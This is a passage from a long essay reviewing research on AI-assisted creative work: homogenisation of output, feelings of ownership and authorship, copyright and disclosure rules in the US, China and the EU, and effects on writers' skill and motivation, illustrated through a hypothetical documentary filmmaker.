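A group's essays can become more like the AI's overall and still look varied if they are of two kinds. If 47 of every 100 people with the chatbot had submitted essays like the AI's own, and the other 53 had written as people did without AI, the variety within the two kinds would give a dispersion of 0.53 × 0.179 + 0.47 × 0.065, or about 0.125. The gap between the two kinds would add at least 0.04, for a total of about 0.17. That is nearly as high as the unaided group's 0.179, even though almost half the essays would be very much alike. The real group didn't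 split this neatly, but 29% of its essays contained no copied AI text and many others contained a lot, so this probably happened to some extent.

Shared source texts may also matter. Everyone in the Engage-to-Unlock experiment read the same four summaries, which could have left the AI with less variety to remove. People copied little from the summaries, about 5% of an essay without AI and 3% with the standard chatbot, but they could still have used the same arguments. Shared sources can't be the whole explanation, though, because the people writing about the camera all had the same list of features and AI still made their pitches more alike.

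The choice of model probably explains less. Su and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than GPT-4, but its own essays were still very similar. None of these experiments compared finished work from old and new models on the same task, so the model may still have a smaller effect.

The choice of measure could easily change how varied the work appears. Nine of Jo and Raghavan's 28 comparisons showed no clear loss of variety, and Su and colleagues used only one embedding model. Li and colleagues warn that paraphrasing can raise a diversity score without changing the story. In two of their all-AI chains, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter, and the stories differ mainly in how they set up his background.

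The disagreement may therefore be smaller than it looks. The AI's drafts were similar to one another in all the newer experiments, and the variety of the finished work seems to depend heavily on how many people keep those drafts.

### Sameness in images

There is less evidence about images. All six diversity experiments that Holzner and colleagues combined used text. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) concerns visual creativity, but how creative pictures are does not determine how similar they are to one another.

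*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) cites tests in which a lack of variety in AI images held back the creative work of people without design training. It also cites evidence that image generators favour certain genders, places and social backgrounds. Repeated requests for "a swimmer" may therefore keep producing the same sort of person.

Researchers can also calculate dispersion for pictures, using a model that turns each picture into numbers. The result depends on which features those numbers reflect. If they mainly reflect the subject, twelve pictures of Maureen at the pool might score as nearly identical, even though the filmmaker cares about differences in the light.

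### What an author, an editor and a tool maker can check

The filmmaker can find out how much she relied on the AI if she keeps her brief and the AI's drafts. Her word processor can compare the final narration with the last draft, and she can ignore matches that came from her brief. To catch borrowed ideas, she has to list the main points of the narration and check where each one first appeared.

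She can't see what other people are writing with the same tool, but she can get a rough idea by sending her original 15-word brief in five new chats. If an idea turns up in 30% of the AI's answers, five answers have an 83% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). If her opening is among them, other people are probably getting the same suggestion. That wouldn't be a reason to drop it, since an obvious opening may suit the film.

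An editor or competition judge can compare the many pieces they receive. With 200 entries there are 19,900 pairs, so software has to find the most similar pairs, and the editor can then read a dozen of those for shared plots as well as shared wording. Entries from an earlier year with the same theme would provide a baseline. Similarity alone can't show that anyone used AI, because two entrants may have read the same article. Editors can also tell people in advance that originality counts, much as Jo and Raghavan did with their bonuses.

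Only the tool maker can see what the AI offers all its users. The maker can send the same request 100 times and measure how varied the answers are, then try mixing models or offering ideas instead of finished text. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a technique for steering a model away from its most common answers, which raised semantic diversity by 85% to 167%. In a test with 16 people, 69% were willing to use the strong version for several tasks, compared with 19% for the ordinary versions.

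Those diversity figures describe what the AI produces, so the tool maker should also check the finished work, at least where people write inside the tool and agree to share it. Acceptance rates won't show whether finished works are similar, because the rate would be 100% even if everyone accepted the same opening for their film.

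## Claiming authorship and taking responsibility

The filmmaker now has to decide what the credits of her pool film should say. If she is credited with "Written by", viewers would take the narration as her work and know whom to complain to if it is wrong. She might feel that the whole film is hers but hold no copyright in parts of it.

### Ownership in Doki and in writing experiments

People who made videos with Doki, Adobe's experimental tool, said the videos felt like their own, even when the agents had done almost everything. A designer who used to make documentaries told Liu and colleagues that he felt this way because "I get to decide what every item looks like." The software engineer, who was only typing commands by his last video, quoted a saying he credited to Andy Warhol, that art is the process of an artist selecting. The programme manager compared herself to a film director who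 works with an agent instead of people.

Most writing experiments have found that AI help lowers psychological ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people each write an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. Suggestions appeared only when the writer asked and were never longer than a sentence.

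| Compared with the email | Proposal, plain suggestions | Cover letter, "Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, out of 7 | 1.03 lower | 0.85 lower |
| Mental workload, out of 7 | 0.88 lower | 0.91 lower |
| Quality, out of 7 | 0.28 lower | No clear difference |
| Share of the text from AI | 31% | 28% |

Nobody wrote the email with AI or the other two texts without it, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the task. People may care less about a proposal for an imaginary product. But a cover letter is about the writer, so the drop for the cover letter is harder to explain that way.

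The evidence on style is firmer. The researchers randomly chose half the participants to supply a sample of their own writing, which the AI then imitated. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher, offsetting 40% to 50% of the drop. The share of AI text in their writing was also about five percentage points higher, so a larger share doesn't always make a piece feel less like the writer's own. But they knew they had supplied a sample, so some of the gain may have come from feeling they had contributed.

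### Why the results conflict less than they seem to

The Doki participants said they felt ownership, while the writing experiments measured how much ownership fell compared with unaided work. Both can be true of the same person. Someone who would rate their ownership of a handmade video at 6 out of 7 and of an AI-assisted one at 5 would still tell an interviewer that the AI-assisted video is theirs.

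In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 250 British adults to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and to rate how authentic they had felt while making each. Feeling authentic is close to feeling ownership, but not the same. The average rating was 6.21 out of 7 for the unaided work and 4.97 for the AI-assisted work, which is clearly lower but still above the middle of the scale.

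Liu and colleagues had no such comparison, and they interviewed people about a tool the researchers had built, which may have encouraged kind answers. Still, it is surprising that people who wrote so little of their own scripts felt so strongly about the results, and there are several possible reasons.

### Choices and effort

The Doki participants said they felt ownership because they had made the choices. The content creator said she credited Midjourney for images she made with it, because other people with similar prompts would get nearly the same picture. With Doki, she said, "every choice of image or cut made me feel I'm a video maker." She was also the participant who didn't really read the agent's scripts, so her sense of ownership came from the parts she looked at.

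Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*. They asked people to describe one recent AI-assisted task that felt like their own and one that didn't. People tended to disown work when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. One participant said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

The number of choices can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' participants requested every suggestion and decided whether to accept it, and their sense of ownership still fell. Feeling in control doesn't guarantee a feeling of authorship. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) describes a creative tool that people adjust before the AI produces anything. Seven of the eight participants rated each feeling on a scale where 3 meant that it was preserved, and control averaged 3.89 but authorship 2.75.

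People can also feel in control when they aren't. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) gave 18 writers one of three interfaces that all added a paragraph to the writer's story in the same way. One presented the AI as a partner in a chat window and another as a magic quill with sparkles. The third looked like a tool, with menus for tone and style and sliders for creativity and verbosity, but none of these settings did anything. Some writers felt more confident because they could adjust them, although one noticed that the sliders made little difference.

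The study's title comes from a novelist's story about pancake mix in the 1950s. As he told it, people felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the makers told them to add an egg. "You didn't actually have to add the egg," he said, but adding it made people feel they had made the pancakes themselves.

Carrera and colleagues think the partner interface made writers care more about who contributed the ideas, while the tool made them look for control in its settings. The evidence is weak because only six people used each interface. According to the list of participants, one person they quote on the partner interface had used the tool instead.

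Effort matters to some people, including a poet in the study who said he would need to have "sweated it out" before he could call a text his own. But it explains little of the drop in authenticity that Carson and colleagues measured. Of the 1.24-point gap between unaided and AI-assisted work, they linked 0.16 points to people seeing the AI-assisted work as less effortful and 0.51 to their feeling that it contained less of their love. The result for love may be partly circular, because someone who says a work contains their love is already saying that it is personal. People also chose which works to recall, and may have used AI for the ones they cared less about.

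People using Doki took minutes to make videos that would otherwise have taken weeks and still called them their own, so effort is an even worse explanation for their sense of authorship.

### Medium and profession

People may find it easier to feel like the author of an AI-generated video than of an AI-generated essay because they can compare themselves to a film director, who is respected without acting or operating the camera. Someone who tells others what to write and signs the result can be compared to a ghostwriter's client, which is less flattering.

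The comparison with directing overstates what some Doki users do. *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership* (Polimetla and Gero, 2025) separates several things that can make a work feel like one's own, including control over decisions, effort, and physically working on the piece. Someone who fills in a paint-by-numbers kit does all the painting but decides almost nothing. A patron who commissions a painting has a vision for it but leaves much of the control to the artist. A Doki user who sends one line and accepts the film is closer to the patron, while one who rejects shots and rewrites scenes is closer to a director.

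Nobody has compared videos and texts that the same people made with similar AI help, so the effect of the medium is mostly a guess. The medium also can't explain why the content creator credited Midjourney for some AI pictures and herself for others. People don't always feel more ownership of creative work, either. According to *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Wasi and colleagues found that people felt less ownership of AI-generated poems than of AI-generated emails.

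People's professions seem to affect which parts of a work they need to make themselves. The professional writers in Carrera and colleagues' study tended to stress style and wording, while the others stressed ideas. This fits Doki fairly well, since a person who cares mainly about the idea loses little by handing over the execution. The two animators, who cared about execution, didn't use the agents. Carson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by He in which experts lost more ownership than novices.

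But training in a craft doesn't always have this effect. In *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026), a survey at the Politecnico di Milano, only 31% of respondents reported losing ownership or creative agency when they used AI.

### Work people could not have made alone

Wei and colleagues found that people tended to feel more ownership of work they couldn't have done without AI. Asked about a task that felt like their own, only 42% said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63% for a task that didn't. Two people who had wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't illustrate them used AI to draw the pictures, and felt great ownership of the results.

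Four Doki participants similarly said they would never have made a video story without the tool, so the AI didn't replace anything they would have enjoyed making. By contrast, someone writing an email with AI suggestions can easily imagine the email they would have written alone, and may notice that this one sounds different.

The survey can't show that being unable to do the work causes ownership, because people chose which tasks to describe, and the ones they disowned were often routine emails or formatting they hadn't wanted to do. Each kind of task drew fewer than 60 answers, mostly from heavy AI users in the researchers' networks.

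Some people also disowned work because it was beyond their abilities. One had produced a program they didn't understand and wouldn't have called it their work. Perhaps claiming authorship depends on being able to judge the result. The content creator can't draw, but she can see whether a picture matches her story.

The best explanation is probably that people seem to feel AI-assisted work is theirs when they decide the parts they care about, can judge the rest, and don't see the AI take over work they would rather do themselves. This fits most of the Doki interviews and the writing experiments, but no experiment has tested it directly.

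### Signing work that doesn't feel like one's own

People also sign work they don't feel they own. Draxler and colleagues named this the "AI ghostwriter effect" in 2024. As Joshi and Vogel describe it, people whose whole message came from an AI felt little ownership of it but didn't name the AI as its author. According to Carrera and colleagues, they were also more willing to claim authorship when an AI helped them than when a person did.

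*Vibe Interventions* (2026) notes that people in Draxler and colleagues' experiments felt a text was more their own when they had more influence over it, but not when it was personalised. The finding on personalisation conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' result for style matching. Draxler and colleagues used language models that are now very old, and a better imitation of someone's style might have more effect.

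Signing an AI-drafted text isn't necessarily dishonest. A person may sign a message to show that they stand behind it, and an AI can't be embarrassed by it or apologise for it.

It is more worrying if people misjudge how much the AI did. Vintar, Brglez and colleagues looked for this in *Who's driving?*, using interviews Anthropic had published with 125 creative professionals. Many described handing a lot of work to AI, then said they made all the decisions. Counts of phrases such as "I use AI" and "I make the decision" showed the same shift between parts of the interviews.

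The questions may have caused much of this shift. People who hear "Walk me through how AI fits into your creative process" will naturally talk about AI, and people asked who makes the decisions will talk about decisions. Both answers can be true, since a person can make every decision while the AI does most of the work.

Nine other creative professionals then judged the AI's share in 120 of the interviews, without seeing the answers about who was in charge. On average, they put its share of the ideas at 32% and its share of the authorship at 24%, though the authorship figure was 40% or more in a quarter of the interviews. But they hadn't seen any of the work, and one gave the AI no authorship in any interview because the law doesn't recognise it as an author. Vintar and colleagues say their results only "weakly support" the idea that creative professionals understate AI's part.

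Some people may forget which parts of their work they did with AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems and wrote a sentence about each, using a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. A week later, the researchers asked them which ideas and sentences they had produced with AI.

People made the most mistakes when they had used AI for either the idea or the sentence, but not both. The odds of correctly remembering where an idea came from were 95% lower when they had used AI only for the idea, and 86% lower when they had used it only for the sentence, than when they had done both themselves. If people were right 90% of the time about their unaided work, for example, they would be right 31% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. People also thought they remembered better than they did.

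A writer may also make the opposite mistake and credit the AI with their own idea. The filmmaker's saved drafts are a better guide than her memory when she writes the credits.

### Copyright in the United States

A person can feel like the author of a work without being its legal author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office published a report on which AI-assisted works copyright can protect. It concluded that, with current tools, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to make them the author of the output.

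The Office's example was a picture of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or colouring, and the generator added an unrequested human hand. Repeating or revising a prompt doesn't change the Office's answer, because the person is still waiting to see what the generator produces. Picking one picture from several doesn't change it either, which goes against a Doki user's feeling that selecting is what makes an artist.

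A person can still hold copyright in their own text or drawing where it remains visible in the result, in creative changes they make to the output, and in a creative arrangement of generated pieces. The day after it published the report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had repeatedly selected areas of an AI image and generated replacements for them. The registration covers how he selected and arranged the pieces.

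The courts have since confirmed that an author must be human, but have said less about prompts. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Thaler listed the machine as the only author, the appeals court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute.

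Jason Allen's case is closer to what Doki users do. He says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture with Midjourney. The US Copyright Office refused to register it when he wouldn't exclude the generated parts from his claim, and he sued in 2024.

*Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) points out that phrases such as "significant human contribution" remain loosely defined. One proposal in *Examining the Challenges of Intellectual Property in AI-Generated Productions* (2026) is to treat the user as the creator only if the output is predictable and fully under their control. Most Doki users would struggle to meet that standard, since nine of the ten said its output often failed to match their prompts.

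### A different answer in China

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man held the copyright in a picture of a young woman that he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It found that he had used his own aesthetic judgement in choosing the prompts and settings and repeatedly adjusting them. A blogger who had used the picture without permission had to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, or about $70.

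This doesn't protect every generated picture in China. In a case it publicised in 2025, the same court rejected a claim because the person couldn't produce the original records of how they made the picture. Uncertainty about copyright and authorship limited what the Chinese digital painters whom Meng and colleagues interviewed were willing to hand over to AI.

### A picture book in parts

Suppose an author writes a picture book about a dragon and uses AI to illustrate it. For most pages she generates 12 pictures from a prompt and picks one. For the cover she uploads her own sketch and has the AI colour it in. On one page she repaints the dragon's face and wings by hand. She also asks the AI for a closing rhyme and keeps it unchanged.

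| Part of the book | Does US copyright probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| The story she wrote | Yes |
| The AI's closing rhyme | No |
| A picture she chose from 12 | No |
| The cover | Yes, for the parts of her sketch that are still visible |
| The repainted page | Yes, for her repainting, if it is creative enough |
| The arrangement of words and pictures | Yes, if it is creative enough |

A rival could therefore put one of the unedited pictures on a mug, but couldn't reprint her story or copy the whole book. This closely follows the Office's 2023 decision on *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from Midjourney. The Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the individual pictures, and found that small changes to a character's mouth were too minor to qualify for copyright.

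In China, the author might also have a claim to the unedited pictures if she had refined her prompts carefully and kept a record. One prompt and a quick choice would be much weaker evidence.

### What people have to disclose

Anyone who registers a work with the US Copyright Office must declare any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. The dragon book's author would have to list the pictures and the rhyme.

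Amazon's self-publishing service asks authors to declare text, pictures or translations that AI created, even if they edited them heavily. They don't have to mention AI that only suggested ideas or corrected their own work. The copyright rule is different. An author who repaints an AI-generated page could gain some copyright in it, but she would still have to declare it to Amazon.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract required Hollywood studios to tell writers if any material the studios gave them was AI-generated. It also barred studios from treating an AI as a writer. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed.

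Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. They must also disclose realistic AI-generated images of real people, though creators of clearly artistic works can do this less obtrusively. If the filmmaker releases the pool film in the EU with a lifelike generated clip of Maureen, she should disclose that the clip is AI-generated.

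Where no rule applies, people decide whether to disclose AI use partly by how they expect others to react. Wei and colleagues found that people's willingness to do so often had little to do with how proud they were of the work. Some feared that a simple "made with AI" label would erase their own contribution, and preferred to explain what the AI had done.

The filmmaker could do that in one line of the credits: "Written by me from an AI draft, with generated storyboards." This is more informative than a label, and she wouldn't have to work out a percentage.

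### Answering for the result

Wei and colleagues also found that people felt little responsibility for work they didn't understand. One person expected to be annoyed if they ever had to fix their AI-generated program. Other people will usually still hold AI users responsible for such work, as readers did when a newspaper supplement recommended books that didn't exist.

Before a filmmaker puts her name on narration that AI drafted, a reasonable test is whether she can explain each important choice and say how she knows each fact. If she can't, she should check the passage or cut it. A note in the credits about the AI's role doesn't replace this test, because viewers who read it still can't tell which sentences are wrong.

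Copyright doesn't determine who is responsible either. The filmmaker may have no copyright in a sentence the AI wrote about Maureen, but if it is false, Maureen can fairly blame the filmmaker for putting it in the film.

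## Keeping skill and motivation when drafts are generated

The filmmaker may be happy with the pool film, but if AI drafts all her narrations from now on, she might write worse without it, enjoy the work less, or start asking for a draft before she has thought about the subject. These problems can occur separately. She could keep her skill but find the work dull, or enjoy directing an agent so much that she doesn't notice her own writing getting worse.

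Each cost needs a different kind of study.

| Possible cost | A study that could show it |
|---|---|
| Weaker unaided work | Randomly assign people to work with or without AI for months, then have everyone do new work alone, and test them again later |
| Less enjoyment or meaning | Ask both groups how they feel over the same months, and see who chooses to carry on |
| A habit of asking first | Afterwards, give both groups free access to AI and record how long they work before using it |

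A single session can't show that any of these harms last. Someone who uses AI for half an hour and then loses access to it may do badly because they are tired or annoyed, and recover by the next day.

A real loss of skill would also be hard to see so early. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, treats a writer's judgment as a stock that fades with disuse and that practice tops up. In an invented example, the filmmaker's skill starts at 100 and changes like this:

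next month's skill = 0.95 × this month's skill + practice

Writing a narration herself adds 5 points, editing an AI draft adds 2.5, and accepting one as it is adds nothing.

| Skill after | Writes it herself | Edits a draft | Accepts a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 97.5 | 95 |
| 12 months | 100 | 77 | 54 |

If writers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a researcher would need about 570 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference between writing and editing after one month. After a year, fewer than ten in each group would be enough. So finding no loss in a short study is weak evidence that skill has not faded, and a large loss in a short study probably reflects something other than fading skill.

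### Creative tasks after the AI is gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people did creative tasks with AI and then without it. In the first, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as using trousers as a flag. For three objects, they saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, seven general strategies for finding ideas, or nothing. They then played a computer game for a minute and thought of uses for one more object without help.

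In the second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". On three problems, the AI gave some people the answer and others a list of related words to help them find it. Everyone then did two problems alone.

Ready-made ideas and answers led to no statistically clear loss in either experiment, but coaching did. People who had seen strategies came up with uses that were less original than those from people who had worked without AI. People who had received related words were 10.6 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% range from 2.7 to 18.6.

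We might have expected the reverse, since a coach leaves the thinking to the person. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the longer guidance may have tired people or made them dependent on it. The guidance was also a fixed block of text, whereas a real coach responds to what someone tries. The analysis of the word problems seems to count each person's two answers as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is. I would not avoid coaching tools because of this result, but we can't assume that they protect skill.

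The ideas group also relied on the AI very little. The AI's ideas scored nearly half a point higher for originality, on a five-point scale, than the ideas the group submitted. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who accept most of what an agent writes.

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students for longer. About half used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, and everyone worked without it on the days before and after. The table shows how novel their suggested uses for an object were. The object changed each day, so scores can only be compared between the two groups on the same day.

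| Novelty score | Never had ChatGPT | ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Day 6 | 14.8 | 39.8 |
| Day 7, everyone alone | 13.0 | 17.6 |

The ChatGPT group lost most of its large advantage when the tool was taken away, but it didn't fall below the others. On day 30, when everyone again worked alone, the paper's text reports no clear difference in novelty, while one of its tables shows the ChatGPT group ahead. These scores don't show a loss of creative ability, although the researchers conclude that ChatGPT limits it in the long run.

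The study's evidence on the similarity of ideas is more worrying. At the start, ideas were about equally similar within each group. On day 30, the average similarity was 0.39 among people who had used ChatGPT and 0.33 among the rest. Perhaps the ChatGPT users had picked up some of its usual approaches. With about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate loss of skill.

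### The essay study with the brain scans

The best-known claim of lasting harm comes from Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Over four months, 54 people wrote essays while sensors on their heads recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. After three sessions, 18 people returned for a fourth, where those from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and those from the group without tools used ChatGPT.

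Kosmyna and colleagues reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain areas and were worst at quoting their own essays. These effects didn't fully disappear when they wrote without it in the fourth session.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, object that a study of this design would need about 159 people to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. People also wrote about familiar topics in the fourth session, so practice could explain some of the changes. To rule that out, the study needed groups who returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* is also inconsistent about which of the two groups that switched tools quoted more accurately.

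Their criticism of the brain data also matters. The paper counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, and a group with fewer of these isn't necessarily thinking less. Failing to quote a sentence that ChatGPT wrote also doesn't mean someone has become a worse writer.

People who wrote alone first and then got ChatGPT had more brain activity after the switch, according to The Hechinger Report. That is encouraging for anyone who likes to write before asking the AI, but the increase could also come from working with an unfamiliar tool.

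### Evidence from fractions and hospitals

The clearest losses are in mathematics. Fourie describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with almost a thousand secondary-school students. Those who practised with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better while they had it, but 17% worse than the others once it was removed. A version that gave hints and withheld answers largely prevented the loss. This last result is hard to reconcile with Kumar and colleagues' result for coaching, though the mathematics students were learning a method and had a tutor that responded to them.

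In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked adults to solve fraction problems. They gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those problems, compared with 74% for the group that never had AI. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by asking GPT-5.

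A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the other group 77%. The AI group also skipped more problems in the first experiment, but there was no clear overall difference in the second. The sessions took about 15 minutes and pay didn't depend on right answers, so some people may have stopped trying when the sidebar disappeared.

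The longer-term studies did not use random assignment. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of ten years of data from a tutoring program, which found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily do for them and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detector and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed in the clinics over the same period.

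Multi-year studies of creative work don't test whether people lose skill by using AI. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) reports yearly interviews with Chinese digital painters about their attitudes toward AI and their use of it. Interviews can't show whether the painters draw worse without AI, which would take a drawing test.

### Practising with AI and writing better alone

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Coach not crutch* that practising with AI can improve how people write without it. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool, some practised without the tool, and some didn't practise. Afterwards, everyone rewrote another letter without help.

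People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, and by 0.41 the next day. They had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. When other people chose between pairs of letters, they picked the AI group's letters 54% of the time, compared with 50% for letters by people who had practised alone.

A later experiment suggested why. People who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as people who practised with the tool, so they seem to have learned from a good example. People who practised without the tool were no better the next day than people who hadn't practised at all.

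The researchers built the tool to apply the same five principles they used to score the letters, so it demonstrated exactly the skills they tested. Cutting a wordy letter is also much easier to copy from an example than deciding what a swimming pool means to a town. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that less effort always means less learning. They also suggest a use for drafts the filmmaker doesn't want to keep. She could study how the AI shortened a paragraph, close the draft, and shorten the next paragraph herself.

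### Enjoyment and effort

In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 students at UK universities to write with or without ChatGPT. Each student wrote about 100 words on uses for a printer that could print anything in the year 2097. The texts written with ChatGPT generally contained more ideas and fewer errors, and took less time to write.

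The students rated creative writing on scales from 1 to 5, before and after. In three of the study's four groups, enjoyment and perceived value fell clearly among those who used ChatGPT and hardly changed among those who didn't. The exception was native English speakers who had used ChatGPT before. AI made them faster but didn't clearly improve their texts. They may have known what to expect, or the group of 53 may have been too small to reveal a drop.

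About a quarter of the students told to use ChatGPT had it write the whole text, so they had no writing of their own to enjoy. The students also had no choice about using it, so the result may not apply to someone who hands over only the parts she dislikes.

Just believing that AI did the creative part may discourage people. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) surveyed 1,511 people in the US and 2,117 in the Netherlands for *When AI Does the Work*. Everyone judged the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half were told that a marketing professional had written them, and half that AI software had. At the end, people could offer a slogan of their own.

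The AI label lowered the task's perceived meaning by 0.07 standard deviations, which is very small. It also lowered the share of people who offered a slogan by 3.4 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 24%. People thought the slogans were worse when they believed AI had written them, which should have encouraged them to offer better ones. *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' own summary published by Brookings, describes the effects as similar in both countries, but in the working paper, the effect on effort came mainly from the Dutch participants.

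Nobody in this experiment worked with AI, and offering one slogan is weak evidence of motivation. The paper also cites a study by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people put more effort into a later reading task.

Feelings about a new tool can also change quickly. In Noy and Zhang's experiment with professionals, access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but Nikolova and colleagues report that the effect was gone after two weeks. An early drop in enjoyment might fade too. Fourie cites four experiments by Wu and colleagues in which people were more bored when they went back to working alone after using AI, and one by Fan and colleagues that found no loss of motivation.

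### The habit of asking first

There is little direct evidence on whether using AI becomes a habit. In the Venice experiment on creative writing, people who had used AI more in the past also used it more for the task, but they may always have been keener on it. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that students could enter a cycle in which delegating weakens their skills and weaker skills make them delegate more. The worry is reasonable, but the researchers raise it only as a possibility. To test it, a study would have to track the same people's skills and delegation over time.

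People can also pick up more useful habits from AI. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asked actors questions about their characters and did none of the writing. After losing access to it, the actors rated their tendency to remember its style of questioning or ask themselves similar questions at an average of 4.87 on a scale from 1 to 7, only a little above the midpoint. These ratings were self-reported.

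Asking the AI first does no harm when the person doesn't care about the task. For the filmmaker, opening the chat window before she can say what her next film is about would be a sign of trouble.

### The case for delegating

Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, argues that whether delegation harms a writer depends on which part of writing they delegate. He says that putting a problem into words for the first time builds judgment, but turning an account the writer already has into good prose often doesn't. A researcher writing in a second language may need three hours for a page that takes a native speaker one hour. Delegating the wording saves most of that time without changing her evidence.

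Faster drafting can also mean more thinking. In Fourie's example, a writer has 40 hours, and each new version of an argument takes seven hours to write and one to check, so she can try five versions. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, she can try 20, provided she still checks each one. He recommends that writers produce their own account first and delegate the language afterwards.

This division suits a documentary better than a poem, where the wording may be the whole point. Fourie also acknowledges that the evidence is uneven. He predicts that a generated first draft pulls a writer towards its framing, but acknowledges that nobody has tested this on scholars.

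Some people would produce nothing if they couldn't delegate. The Doki users and picture-book makers who couldn't have managed without AI didn't lose any practice by using it. Some might have learned to draw eventually, but most people with an idea for a picture book don't learn.

Directing and selecting are skills too, and someone who uses agents every day may get better at them, though this doesn't seem to happen automatically. In the month-long study of students, those with ChatGPT were generally no better than those without it at picking out their own most creative idea. In the field experiment that MIT Sloan described, AI mainly helped employees who already monitored and adjusted how they worked. A film director's judgment also comes partly from having made things, so a person who only selects may find it harder to develop that judgment.

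### Beginners

People who want to become good at something but can't yet judge a draft probably have the most to lose. According to Fourie, skilled writers treat a first draft as material to rework, while novices tend to keep the first version they manage to produce. If the draft is generated, a novice may keep a version they didn't produce. Researcher Meyer told The Hechinger Report that she worries about giving AI tools to very weak writers and to young children who haven't learned basic writing skills.

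We can't count on beginners to outgrow unreflective use of AI. The students in *Thinking Less, Trusting More* didn't use it more reflectively as they advanced through their studies.

But beginners can do better with help than by struggling alone. Fourie cites older research in which true beginners learned more from worked examples than from unguided attempts, while people with some preparation could benefit from trying first. In the cover-letter experiment, weak writers gained about as much from AI as strong ones. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated people who had used AI did modestly better on unaided questions straight afterwards. Because the questions were about the task they had just done, this may reflect memory more than skill.

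The cover-letter writers had a lesson first, so they knew what to look for in the AI's version. A beginner who asks an agent for a screenplay gets an example but no lesson.

### What to do about it

| Practice | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Regularly do the part you want to stay good at without AI | Fairly well for mathematics, but only indirectly for creative work |
| Study a good AI revision, then do the next piece alone | Well for cover letters a day later, untested for stories or films |
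| Write your own account before delegating the wording | A sensible argument, with mixed results from experiments on thinking first |
| Ask for hints instead of answers | Mixed, since hints helped in school mathematics and hurt on word puzzles |
| Keep the parts you enjoy | Weakly, from short experiments in which people couldn't choose what to delegate |
| Teach beginners what a good draft looks like before they generate one | Partly, because the cover-letter experiment didn't test AI without the lesson |

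The first practice needn't take much time. The filmmaker could write the opening and ending of each narration herself and let the AI draft the captions and funding forms. If she hates writing narration and loves editing pictures, she might reasonably edit the pictures herself and let the AI draft the narration, accepting that her writing will get worse.

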